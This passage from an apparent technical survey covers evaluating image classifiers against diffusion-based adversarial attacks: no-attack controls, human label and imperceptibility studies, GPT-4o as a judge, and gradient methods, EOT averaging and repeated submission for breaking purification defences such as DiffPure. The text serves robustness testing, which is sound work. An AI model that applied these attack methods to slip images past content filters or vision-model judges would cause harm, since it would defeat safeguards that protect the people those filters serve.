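After three rounds, the example caption describes a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup, surrounded by tiny orbiting planets, against a blurred pond. In one test of four ImageNet classifiers, average accuracy fell from 77.0% after one round to 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three.

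The detector is the main check that a picture matches its label, and it makes mistakes. When seven people checked 699 generated pictures, they found that the detector had accepted 79 that didn't contain the object and rejected 99 that did. Its reported precision was 84%, so roughly one accepted picture in six lacked the object. The search probably makes this worse because it favors pictures that raise the surrogate's loss, and a missing object also raises it. If five pictures pass and each has an independent 16% chance of lacking the object, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%, and the search is likely to pick such a picture. The 699 pictures were a uniform sample across the three rounds, so they don't show how often the hardest pictures are invalid.

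Some answers scored as errors may be correct. Adding a hot-air balloon produced the hardest picture more often than any other edit, and it lowered accuracy by 11.9 points compared with other edits of the same source. ImageNet has a balloon class, so a picture of a dog beside a balloon has two reasonable labels. Adding another subject also caused larger drops than changing the object or its setting. An evaluator can avoid this problem by prohibiting edits that add an object from another class, or by accepting the label of any object that people agree is present.

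A related method, SEFAR (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), gives engineers more information about what causes failures. It organises possible changes into a tree, such as vehicle, then colour, then blue. A diffusion model changes one feature at a time, and a second model searches for features that the failures share. In one driving test, the car was required not to accelerate towards a close vehicle ahead. Changing that vehicle to a truck caused more failures than changing it to any other vehicle type. SEFAR also found that teal vehicles caused failures, although the tree did not include teal.

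### Results on adversarially trained models

Chen, Cheng and colleagues give the widest comparison of these attacks on adversarially trained models. They tested four such models, all Inception-type ImageNet classifiers, three of which have the same architecture as the ordinary Inception-v3. The table shows percentage accuracy for the ordinary Inception-v3, for one of the three adversarially trained models that share its architecture, and on average for all four adversarially trained models. "Runner-up guidance" is the push towards the class that the target model ranks second.

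| Attack | Access to the tested model | Ordinary Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 80.5 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| DiffAttack | None (transfer) | 34.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ACA | None (transfer) | 32.8 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| NatADiff | None (transfer) | 30.1 | 33.6 | 34.5 |
| Query attack, 360 queries | Probabilities | 10.8 | 15.9 | 15.5 |
| Query attack, 720 queries | Probabilities | 5.3 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
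| Query attack, 725 queries, runner-up guidance | Probabilities | 2.1 | 6.2 | 5.5 |

Adversarial training gave very little protection. The adversarially trained Inception-v3 in the table was 2.6 to 8.1 points more accurate than the ordinary one under each attack, but it was already 3.9 points more accurate on unaltered photographs.

DiffAttack had no access to the tested models, whereas the query attack used hundreds of their outputs for each image. The gap between 43.9% and 5.5% therefore doesn't show that DiffAttack is a weak way to change an image. A model that keeps 43.9% accuracy against transferred images could do far worse if the same method used that model's gradients.

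It is also unclear how many of the images behind the 5.5% still show the right class. Chen, Cheng and colleagues checked them with automatic measures, including FID, LPIPS and measures of pixel and structural similarity, but not with human raters. FID was 67.8 with the guidance and 59.2 without it. FID describes a whole set of images, so it can't show whether one hound now looks like another breed. Fazlija and colleagues included DiffAttack and ACA in a human study and found that neither was imperceptible.

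The four models use training methods published in 2018, so the results may not apply to current RobustBench leaders. There is less evidence on newer models, but it points the same way. Alotaibi and Ahmed list AdvDiffuser's success rate against RobustBench leaders as nearly 100% when the attacker has access to gradients. *NatADiff* reports that adversarial training gave no meaningful robustness against its transferred images. Sivakumar and colleagues found no significant benefit from adversarial training when they tested a ResNet-50 on their caption-edited images.

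Generative attacks aren't always much more effective than simpler ones. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' own test, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, DiffAttack reduced the average accuracy of the four adversarially trained models to 47.8%, while PI-FGSM, a pixel attack designed to transfer, reduced it to 48.5%. DiffAttack's images had a much better FID, but an evaluator who wanted only to find mistakes would have gained almost nothing from using the diffusion model.

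### The no-attack control

A generator changes a picture even without an attack. It may soften fine texture, shift colours or redraw a small object badly, and some classifiers will fail as a result. Without a control, an evaluation counts these failures as successful attacks.

For the control, the evaluator runs the same images through the same generator with the adversarial objective switched off. Everything else has to match, including the prompt, random seeds, number of steps, resolution, file format and any filter that discards bad pictures. The evaluator then measures accuracy on the originals, the control images and the attack images.

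| Attack family | Matching control |
|---|---|
| Inversion and latent optimisation | Invert and denoise without changing the latent |
| Steered sampling | Set the attack strength c to zero |
| Autoencoder latent | Encode and decode |
| Queries through a diffusion model | Invert and denoise with no query-based updates |
| Caption search | Generate the plain caption, and separately choose edits at random from those that pass the filters |

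Write x for the original, r for its plain regeneration, x′ for the attack image and y for the correct label. A success rate that excludes generator artefacts is

$$\frac{\#\{f(x)=y,\ f(r)=y,\ f(x')\neq y,\ \text{people label } x' \text{ as } y\}}{\#\{f(x)=y,\ f(r)=y\}}$$

Suppose a model correctly labels 890 of 1,000 photographs, 840 of those 890 after plain regeneration, and 340 of those 840 after the attack. If the true label of every attack image is unchanged, the attack's success rate is 500/840, or about 60%. The 50 photographs lost to regeneration are a separate result, but they matter in practice because an attacker may get past a filter just by re-rendering a picture, without an adversarial objective.

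Attacks that start from noise have no original photograph, so the evaluator leaves out x and, for r, uses a picture generated with the same seed.

Published controls suggest that artefacts explain only a small part of these attacks' success on ordinary classifiers. Shaar and colleagues found that encoding and decoding alone succeeded 10.2% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for the full attack. Some of that 10.2% may be photographs that the classifiers already got wrong. Sivakumar and colleagues generated pictures from plain captions and found that accuracy fell by no more than one point. This rules out synthetic style as the main cause, but any unusual scene might still be hard to classify.

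Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested individual components of their attack, which comes close to a control. With mild runner-up guidance but no latent updates, ResNet-50 scored 85.2% and a vision transformer 88.8%, compared with 92.7% and 93.7% on the original images. Adding the latent updates lowered these scores to 14.2% and 17.3%. Na and colleagues made the check when selecting their data, using only photographs whose predicted label did not change after encoding and regeneration.

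Each tested model needs its own control, because models differ in how they handle artefacts and in how many mistakes they make without an attack. Shaar and colleagues report that their ResNet-50 images fooled an adversarially trained target 57.6% of the time. The seven rival attacks scored between 40.9% and 46.5% on that target, even though their success against another defence ranged from 25.2% to 77.4%. The narrow range suggests that the adversarially trained target misclassified around 40% of the photographs before any attack. If so, the new attack caused roughly 17 of the 57.6 percentage points.

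Changing the latent by the same amount in a random direction is also a useful comparison. If accuracy falls almost as far as it does under the attack, the classifier is fragile to changes of that size in general, and the adversarial search adds little to the drop.

### Access, cost and what to run first

Chen, Cheng and colleagues timed most of these attacks on NVIDIA L40 graphics processors, with ResNet-50 as the target or surrogate. Sivakumar and colleagues timed the caption search on different hardware. The last column shows each time multiplied by 1,000.

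| Attack | What it needs | Time per image | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM (pixels) | Gradients of the target or a surrogate | 0.09 s | 1.5 minutes |
| Query attack, 360 queries | The target's probabilities | 10.3 s | 2.9 hours |
| DiffAttack | Gradients of the target or a surrogate | 18.3 s | 5.1 hours |
| Adapted label-only attack, 720 queries | The target's top label | 95.1 s | 26 hours |
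| NatADiff | Gradients of the target or a surrogate | 90.3 s | 25 hours |
| ACA | Gradients of the target or a surrogate | 115.3 s | 32 hours |
| Caption search, three rounds | Loss on the target or a surrogate | 1.68 minutes | 28 hours |

Shaar and colleagues' autoencoder attack took 38 seconds, compared with 68 for DiffAttack on the same older processor. None of these methods requires training a new generator, and DiffAttack needs only one graphics card.

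An evaluator should start with the no-attack control, since it is cheap and every later score depends on it. A fast pixel attack comes next, to show whether a generator finds anything extra. The first generative attack should then use the strongest access available:

- **With the weights,** run DiffAttack or the autoencoder attack using the tested model itself as the surrogate. Transferred images alone will probably make the model look too robust.
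- **With probabilities only,** run the query attack, first without the runner-up guidance so that fewer labels are in doubt.
- **With labels only,** use a label-only search, and report how close the images came to their sources.
- **With no access before submission,** transfer images from several surrogates, because success depends heavily on the choice of surrogate.

The query attack is useful even when the evaluator has the model's weights. If it finds many more mistakes than a gradient attack with the same limits, the gradients are probably misleading, and the gradient attack overestimates the model's robustness. Square Attack provides the same check in AutoAttack.

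If the robustness claim covers new scenes as well as altered photographs, a caption search should follow the tests on edited photographs. The search is slower and its labels need more checking, but it can find failures that no small edit of an existing photograph would reveal. Someone testing a filter for prohibited pictures could start with a caption search, because people trying to get past the filter have no particular photograph to preserve.

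## Checking that attack images keep their label and look unaltered

An attack image may have to pass two checks, one for label validity (people still give it the intended label) and one for *imperceptibility* (people can't tell it from an unaltered image). Papers often report one check as if it covered both, but an image can pass either one and fail the other. A lizard with bright red patches added is obviously altered, but people still call it a lizard. If a generator turns the lizard into a convincing photograph of a frog, the image looks unaltered but no longer fits the label "lizard", so a classifier that calls it a frog is correct.

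The checks a tester needs depend on the claim. To claim that a model misclassifies images that people classify correctly, a tester only needs to check that the images keep their label. To claim that an attack would get past a human guard, or that an adversarial example looks like an ordinary photograph, the tester also needs to check that the images look unaltered.

### Success by changing the label

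An attack's automatic scores can improve while its labels become less accurate. *NatADiff* uses a prompt naming both the true class and the attacker's class, and a setting controls how strongly that prompt affects the picture. Raising the setting from 0.2 to 0.5 increased average success across nine classifiers from 56.8% to 69.5% and improved FID from 66.5 to 61.7. But at high settings, some pictures showed both classes, and others showed only the attacker's class, in which case the classifier's answer was correct. The researchers found this by looking at the pictures, and kept the setting at 0.2.

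A label check can also miss the problem if annotators are asked only about the main subject. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) put a second object in the background to help the attack, such as a castle behind a teapot. They designed a third of the images so that they included an object of the attack's target class. "Castle" is then a reasonable answer, as with the balloons in the caption search. Three annotators chose the "primary subject" of each of 5,400 attack images from four options, and the majority picked the intended subject in 5,398 of them. The annotators should also have been asked which other objects they could see.

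Norm-bounded attacks also need a label check, as Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results showed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives two more examples, in which perturbations within 8/255 turned a house into a road and a sea into a mountain. In an informal test, people at a lecture chose the attacker's label from a short list of classes.

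Poursaeed and colleagues tested separately whether images kept their label and whether they looked real. Nearly every image passed the label check. For the second test, workers said whether images were real or generated. They judged 70.8% of the images with altered style to be real, and 74.3% of those with altered fine detail, compared with 74.7% of images from the same generator with no attack. The attack therefore made workers only slightly more likely to judge an image to be generated. Without the unattacked images for comparison, a reader might have attributed all of those judgments to the attack.

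### How SCOOTER tested imperceptibility

Fazlija and colleagues ran a much more careful test of whether attack images look altered. They had 346 people rate images from three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models. All six attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against l-infinity changes of 4/255, so faint noise was unlikely to fool it. The source images were 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the model labelled correctly. Each showed a single ImageNet object and had no visible watermark or filter.

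Participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment service, and each rated images from one attack:

1. They took a colour-vision test and had to get all five items right.
2. They read an explanation of what counts as a modified image, then had to pick out the modified one in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had made these with an ordinary photo editor, so that nobody practised on a particular attack.
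3. They rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 attack images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").
4. Six attention checks were mixed in. Three were badly corrupted images, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two or more was excluded.

In the first experiment, only 74 of the 128 people invited gave usable ratings after screening. Seventeen failed the colour test, although Prolific had already screened out people who reported colour blindness. Some were probably just inattentive, since many never chose the "I don't see a digit" option.

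This test is hard for an attack to pass because the participants knew that some images were modified and had practised spotting them. A guard glancing at a screen would probably notice less.

### No attack passed

The table shows how often each attack fooled the model and how people rated the images. The gap is the average rating of unaltered photographs minus the average rating of attack images, so a smaller gap means a less visible attack.

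| Attack | Type | Fooled the model | Attack images | Unaltered photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool (NCF) | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

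The gap between the ratings of unaltered and attack images is a better guide than the rating of the attack images alone. All the unaltered photographs came from the same collection, but people trusted them less when the attack images beside them were harder to spot. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments also took longer, about 8 seconds per image compared with about 6 in the other experiments.

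A seventh experiment tested GA-DMI-FSA, an attack built to transfer between models. The attack's gap was 1.01, slightly smaller than AdvPP's, but it fooled the model in only 3.6% of attempts.

In Fazlija and colleagues' averages, the two least visible attacks were also the two least successful, and the most visible was the most successful. Across all seven attacks, the rank correlation between success and the gap is 0.82. These results suggest a trade-off, although the paper concludes that an attack's success rate doesn't correlate with how imperceptible it is. Seven attacks are too few to settle the matter, but an evaluator should be suspicious of any paper that takes its success rate from one setting of an attack and its sample pictures from another.

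There are also too few ratings to decide which individual images to keep in a benchmark. The NCF participants gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 attack images, an average of fewer than two per image. That is plenty for estimating the attack's overall rating.

Nobody asked the participants what the images showed, so the study doesn't measure whether the images kept their labels. This matters most for NCF. If people can still name the objects in its garish images, its 92% success rate is strong evidence that the model isn't robust, even though a person checking the inputs would immediately notice the alteration.

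The results also apply to only one target model. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), which introduced cAdv, reported a far better result for the attack. Workers saw an attack image beside its original for three seconds and had to pick the realistic one. They picked the attack image 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that a robust model may force an attack to make more obvious changes. The short viewing time probably helped cAdv as well. Anyone who claims that an attack is imperceptible should therefore test that claim on images made against the model in question.

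### The equivalence test on AdvPP's figures

Researchers can use an *equivalence test* to check whether two sets of images look the same. The test assumes that the difference is at least as large as some margin, and rejects that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough. An ordinary significance test assumes instead that there is no difference. With too few participants it can miss even a large one, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the images look the same.

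Fazlija and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 rating points in either direction. They based it on how much the average rating of unaltered photographs varied across repeated random draws of 50 participants. The widest range was 0.75 to 1.11. The margin therefore reflects noise in the ratings, and a difference that matters to a human guard could be larger or smaller.

Write D for the gap and s for its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary between repeats of the study. The procedure runs two one-sided tests:

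$$t_{\text{lower}} = \frac{D + 0.2}{s} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{upper}} = \frac{D - 0.2}{s}$$

At the 5% level with about 50 participants, an attack passes if the first value is above roughly 1.68 and the second is below roughly −1.68. For AdvPP,

$$D = 0.587 - (-0.519) = 1.106$$

If s is 0.1, for example, the first value is 13.1, which passes easily but shows only that the attack images don't look *more* real than photographs. The second is 9.1, which fails because it needed to be below −1.68. The published p-values, 2 × 10⁻²³ and 1.000, follow the same pattern. Even with no sampling error, AdvPP's images would have needed an average rating of at least 0.387 to pass, and they got −0.519.

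Failing this test doesn't prove that an attack is visible, because every attack will fail it if the study is too small. If s is larger than 0.2/1.68, or about 0.12, even a gap of exactly zero fails. This seems to have happened in the seventh experiment, where the two p-values imply a standard error of around 0.2, so GA-DMI-FSA could not have passed however good its images were. People did notice the images, though, since the gap of 1.01 is nearly five standard errors from zero. Someone planning such a study should estimate s in a pilot and recruit enough people to bring it well below 0.12.

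### What eight people can show

The study by Shaar and colleagues used 50 images from each of four attacks and 50 clean ones. Its eight participants called 57.0% of DiffAttack's images original rather than modified, compared with 19.0% for the autoencoder attack and 19.2% for a pixel attack called GI-FGSM.

These percentages fit 400 answers per method, which is what eight people would give if each saw all 50 images. If all 400 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 57.0% would be about 5 points. But answers from one person tend to resemble each other, because some people are suspicious of everything and others of nothing. If ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person, then m answers from each of k people are worth about

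$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With k = 8, m = 50 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 400 answers are worth about 68, and the margin of error grows to about 12 points.

The 38-point difference between DiffAttack and the autoencoder attack is about five standard errors, which is enough to show that DiffAttack's images look less altered. The study has far too little data to separate 19.0% from 19.2%. It also doesn't show that DiffAttack is imperceptible, because participants called 91.5% of clean photographs original, 34.5 points more than for DiffAttack's images. Clean photographs are a better baseline than the 50% chance level the paper gives, since people who see one image at a time don't call half of all clean photographs modified. Shaar and colleagues fairly describe the study as a directional signal.

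### Automatic judges

Collecting human ratings is slow, so many papers report image-quality measures instead. Fazlija and colleagues compared the two on the same images. They ranked the six attacks on each of eight standard measures, giving the best attack five points and the worst none. They also gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, much the same instructions as the human participants.

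| Attack, from least to most visible to people | Points from eight image measures (maximum 40) | GPT-4o's average rating | Share GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 17 | 0.50 | 29% |
| ACA | 11 | −0.63 | 61% |
| SemanticAdv | 21 | −0.91 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | 21 | −1.51 | 89% |
| cAdv | 19 | −1.41 | 90% |
| NCF | 31 | −1.50 | 95% |

The image measures rank NCF, the most visible attack, clearly best and the two least visible attacks last. This may be partly because the attacks produced different numbers of images. Seven of the eight measures compare a whole set of attack images with a set of photographs, and the Fréchet distance (the basis of FID) tends to be too high for small sets. NCF succeeded on about 2,700 images and AdvPP on only 241. The ranking by Fréchet distance is almost the same as the ranking by number of images produced. An evaluator who uses such a measure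 should at least compare sets of equal size.

Measures that compare each attack image with its original avoid that problem, but the 15 that Fazlija and colleagues tried did little better. The rank correlation between human ratings and TOPIQ, the best measure overall, was 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and less than 0.14 for the other four attacks.

GPT-4o was much more useful. It classified 96% of the unaltered photographs as real and detected around 90% of the images from four attacks, but it missed most of AdvPP's images, which people on average rated as modified. A judge like this can reject an obvious attack for less than $5 per 3,000 images. Because it makes most of its mistakes on the alterations that are hardest to spot, it can't confirm that a subtle attack leaves images looking unaltered.

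GPT-4o is several generations old, and newer models may well do better. An evaluator can test this by running a new model on the images that Fazlija and colleagues have published and comparing its ratings with the published human ones. Validating a model as a judge can take a lot of work. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a study of hidden triggers in image-generating models, collected 48,000 human assessments to validate a judge based on Google's Gemini.

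The attack may also fool a model judge, a weakness that people mostly don't share. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes attacks that try to make a vision-language model perceive a different picture, using changes of at most 4/255. An image made to fool one classifier could fool the judge by accident, and both would then give the same wrong label. The judge should therefore have no part in making the images, and people should check a random sample of its answers, including those for images it accepted.

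### A protocol for checking labels

**Judges need to know the classes.** Most adults can recognise a teapot, but checking the chest X-rays in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) takes a radiologist. In one example, the attack changed the classifier's prediction from effusion (fluid around the lung) to emphysema. The altered X-ray looks much like the original, but crowd workers can't tell whether it still shows an effusion.

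**Judges should say what the picture shows before they hear about tampering.** Their options should include the intended label, the model's wrong answer and a few similar classes, unmarked and in random order. Judges should be able to tick more than one, which would reveal pictures that contain both objects, such as a teapot with a castle behind it. If the attack is also claimed to be imperceptible, a separate group should judge whether the picture looks altered, because people who are looking for signs of editing may look at the object differently.

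**Judges should have an "unclear" option** so that lucky guesses don't count as recognition. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) includes a "Cannot tell" button for this reason. If three judges must each pick one of four labels for an unrecognisable image, at least two will pick the intended label by chance about 16% of the time. An "unclear" vote should count against the image. Asking judges how sure they are also helps. In the BigGAN study by Reznik and colleagues, the majority correctly predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time overall and about 93% of the time when that person was certain.

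**The agreement rule should be set in advance.** The table compares rules for two kinds of image, assuming that the judges answer independently. Each judge labels a clear image as intended 95% of the time, which allows for slips, and an ambiguous image as intended half the time.

| Votes needed for the intended label | Clear images accepted | Ambiguous images accepted | Votes per clear image |
|---|---|---|---|
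| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 50% | 3 |
| 3 of 3 | 85.7% | 12.5% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 18.8% | 5 |
| 5 of 5 | 77.4% | 3.1% | 5 |
| 3 of 3, or 2 of 3 and then both of two more | 98.0% | 21.9% | 3.3 |

The last rule is a sensible default because it does nearly as well as requiring four votes out of five and needs about a third fewer votes. The usual majority of three is too lenient for generative attacks, because searching for images the classifier gets wrong tends to turn up ambiguous ones.

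**The images shown to judges should include two kinds of control.** Unaltered photographs show how often the judges make mistakes. The pictures already made for the no-attack control show how often the generator makes a picture that doesn't match its label. In *VENOM* (2025), a ResNet-50 correctly labelled only 72% of the unattacked pictures, even after the researchers had removed labels that seemed ambiguous to the generator. The other 28% may include mistakes by both the classifier and the generator, and only people can tell which are which. No judge should see both an attack image and its source, because whichever they saw first would give away the answer to the other.

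**Evaluators should use only answers to control images to exclude careless judges.** Excluding people for their answers to attack images could remove those who disagree with the intended label. Reznik and colleagues looked for very fast answers, mistakes on five easy photographs, inconsistent answers to 30 repeated images and long runs of the same answer. They set these rules in a pilot and then excluded 4 of 64 participants.

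**If there are too many images to check, people can check a random sample.** If 90% of 400 randomly chosen images keep their label, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points. The sample should come from the images counted as successful attacks, because an attack can appear to succeed when the image's true label has changed. For a benchmark that others will reuse, people should check every image.

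A label check costs little compared with the computing time for many attacks. Reznik and colleagues paid $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes, or roughly $256 for 64 people before the recruitment service's fees. They got 10,080 usable judgements, at about 2.5 cents each. At that price, checking 1,000 attack images and 200 controls under the default rule would cost about $100. Participants in that study chose between only two labels, so a longer list might double the cost. A separate imperceptibility study like Fazlija and colleagues' adds about £215 per attack.

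## Testing defences that contain a generative model

Unlike the classifiers tested so far, some defences pass every image through a generative model before classifying it, which makes gradients harder to compute and often makes the answer vary from run to run. On CIFAR-10, the measured robust accuracy of the best-known defence of this kind fell from about 71% in 2022 to 17% in 2025. The defence and the limit on pixel changes stayed the same, but researchers improved the attacks and changed how they counted a success.

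### How diffusion purification works

That defence is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It adds noise to the incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on ordinary images, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. Adding the noise turns the image x into

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

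where ε is random noise and t\* sets the amount, from 0 (none) to 1 (pure noise). With too little noise, the attack survives, and with too much, the object disappears. Nie and colleagues used t\* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, which takes 100 small denoising steps to undo. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.9, and the added noise has a standard deviation of roughly 40 levels out of 255. The attacker can change each value by at most 8.

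There were good reasons to expect DiffPure to work against every kind of attack. Adversarial training prepares a model for the attacks it saw in training, but the diffusion model is trained without attacks, so it isn't tied to one type. Nie and colleagues also proved that adding noise never makes the distribution of attacked images easier to distinguish from that of clean ones. Their tests seemed to confirm the idea. A classifier adversarially trained against l-infinity noise was only 4.8% accurate on images warped by an attack, while one defended by DiffPure was 55.0% accurate. But they acknowledged that DiffPure can't defend against colour changes.

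The proof doesn't establish how much of the attack remains at t\* = 0.1, so it is weaker than it sounds. The noise is larger than the attack at each pixel, but its direction is random, while the attacker's 3,072 small changes all work together. An attack that uses its full limit has an l2 length of 1.74 on the 0–1 scale. Along the attack's direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.17, a tenth of that length. The noise therefore doesn't hide the attack, and the defence depends on the denoiser detecting what remains as unnatural and removing it. The denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker can search for inputs that it handles badly.

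### Getting a gradient through the purifier

To search for such inputs, an attack like PGD needs to know how each input pixel affects the classifier's loss after 100 denoising steps. Ordinary software computes this by storing every intermediate result inside the network at every step, which takes far more memory than a graphics card has. Early tests used approximations:

- **BPDA** (backward pass differentiable approximation) runs the real purifier, but computes the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged.
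- **The adjoint method**, which Nie and colleagues used, recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing the steps. It is exact in theory, but numerical errors can build up.
- **A surrogate process** removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, perhaps 10 instead of 100, so that the whole chain fits in memory. The attacker uses it only for gradients and tests the finished image on the full purifier.

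Lee and Kim (2023) proposed the surrogate process in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* and showed that the choice of gradient method greatly affects measured accuracy. Under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. The drop was larger for GDMP, a purifier that steers the denoising to keep the result close to the input. GDMP kept 75.59% with BPDA and 24.06% with the surrogate.

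*Gradient checkpointing* avoids the approximation by repeating some of the computation:

1. Run the purifier once and save only the image at the end of each denoising step.
2. Go to the last step, run it again from its saved starting image, and this time store everything inside the network.
3. Compute the gradient through that one step, then delete the stored results.
4. Move back one step and repeat, multiplying the gradients together, until reaching the input.

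Write x′ₜ for the image with t steps of noise left to remove. The third step is then the chain rule applied to one link of the chain:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_{t+1}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_t}\cdot\frac{\partial x'_t}{\partial x'_{t+1}}$$

The saved images take little space. A hundred CIFAR-10 images contain 307,200 numbers, or about 1.2 megabytes. The computation takes longer, because the computer runs every denoising step twice.

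Kang, Song and Li (2023) applied checkpointing to this problem in *DiffAttack*, a gradient method that shares its name with Chen, Chen and colleagues' image-redrawing attack. Its memory use stayed almost constant even at 1,000 steps, while an earlier method that stored everything couldn't reach 30 steps.

### Faults in the gradients

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the second run of each step matches the first. Kassis and colleagues inspected the implementations of earlier attacks on purifiers and found faults in all of them.

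| Fault | What goes wrong | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too few EOT samples | The average gradient changes from one set of random runs to the next | The variation kept falling until about 64 samples, but earlier tests typically used 10 to 20 |
| Mismatched time steps | Rounding makes the second run use slightly different times from the first | At DiffPure's CIFAR-10 setting, the error was as large as the gradient itself |
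| Mismatched noise | The second run draws new noise | Little effect on DiffPure, but it can bias the gradient when the steering depends on the noise |
| Missing guidance gradients | The attack ignores the input's effect on the steering | On GDMP, the error grew to many times the size of the true gradient |
| Mismatched step sizes | One program ran the purifier in small steps but computed gradients for larger ones | The error was about as large as the gradient |

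EOT is the averaging that the autoencoder attack used over random crops. Here, the average is over N random runs of the purifier P:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L\big(f(P_i(x)),\,y\big)$$

The random error in this average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so going from 10 runs to 128 makes it about 3.6 times smaller. Kassis and colleagues made this practical by purifying the copies in parallel, which was up to 41 times faster than purifying them one at a time.

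The guidance fault is easy to miss because the program still runs without an error message. In GDMP, the input affects the result both as the starting point for the denoising and as the target that each step steers towards. The steering is itself a gradient, so following its effect requires a gradient of a gradient. Standard software leaves this out unless the programmer requests it.

Kassis and colleagues measured these errors on individual CIFAR-10 images, so the sizes may not be typical. Their repeat of an earlier evaluation is better evidence that the faults matter. Liu and colleagues had used checkpointing to attack DiffPure and reported 62.11% robust accuracy after purifying each finished adversarial image once. With the corrected gradients and 128 EOT samples, robust accuracy was 48.05%, even though the new attack took only ten steps.

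### Why one run per image is not enough

Most early tests purified and classified each finished attack image only once, which ignores an attacker who submits the same image again. If the defence fails independently on each run with probability 0.1, a single-run test gives 90% robust accuracy, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

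In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) accounted for resubmission by purifying each attack image ten times and counting the attack as successful if the defence failed on any run. DiffPure failed on some runs but not others for 46.3% of the attacked images, and a single run can't show how often it fails on a given image.

The average failure rate over all runs doesn't determine how many images survive repeated submissions. Suppose 10% of all runs fail. If every image fails on a tenth of its runs, about 35% of images survive ten submissions, but if a tenth of the images always fail and the rest never do, 90% survive. The tester therefore has to record the results for each image separately.

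The any-of-ten rule also lowers the score when there is no attack. On unaltered images, Wang and colleagues found that DiffPure was right on 90.98% of individual runs but right on all ten runs for only 76.56% of images. DiffPure's worst-of-ten score under attack should be compared with the 76.56%, because comparing it with the 90.98% would attribute to the attack about 14 points that DiffPure loses without one.

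The defender can use repetition too, by purifying the image several times and taking a majority vote. If each run fails 10% of the time, a majority of eleven runs fails only about 0.03% of the time. An attacker who submits the image ten times then succeeds about 0.3% of the time instead of 65%. The extra runs can add little time. Kassis and colleagues needed 5.29 seconds to purify one copy of a CIFAR-10 image and 6.54 seconds to purify ten copies in parallel.

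A vote helps only while most runs give the right answer. If the attacker raises each run's failure probability to 0.6, a majority vote over eleven runs fails 75% of the time, which is worse than a single run. An attack on a voting defence therefore needs an image that fools the classifier on most runs.

### Estimates for DiffPure from 2022 to 2025

All results in this table are for CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. The classifiers are two sizes of WideResNet, a standard image network, and the larger is WideResNet-70-16.

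| Evaluation | Classifier | Attack and gradients | What counts as a failure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 28-10 | AutoAttack, adjoint, 20 EOT samples | One run fails | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 28-10 | PGD with EOT, surrogate | One run fails | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | 28-10 | Gradient attack with an extra loss | One run fails | 46.88% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | 70-16 | Gradient attack with an extra loss | One run fails | 45.31% |
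| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 70-16 | Selective attack, 10 samples | Any of ten runs fails | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | 70-16 | AutoAttack, corrected checkpointing, 10 EOT samples | Any of ten runs fails | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | 70-16 | AutoAttack, corrected checkpointing, 10 EOT samples | The majority of ten runs is wrong | 39.45% |

Nie and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each attacked 512 images, and Kassis and colleagues attacked 256. The drop from about 71% to about 46% came from better attacks, because the tests still used one run per image. Most of the later drop came from counting the defence as beaten if it failed in any of ten runs. The last two rows use the same attack and differ by 22 points only because of the decision rule. Any robust accuracy quoted for DiffPure therefore needs to come with the rule it assumes.

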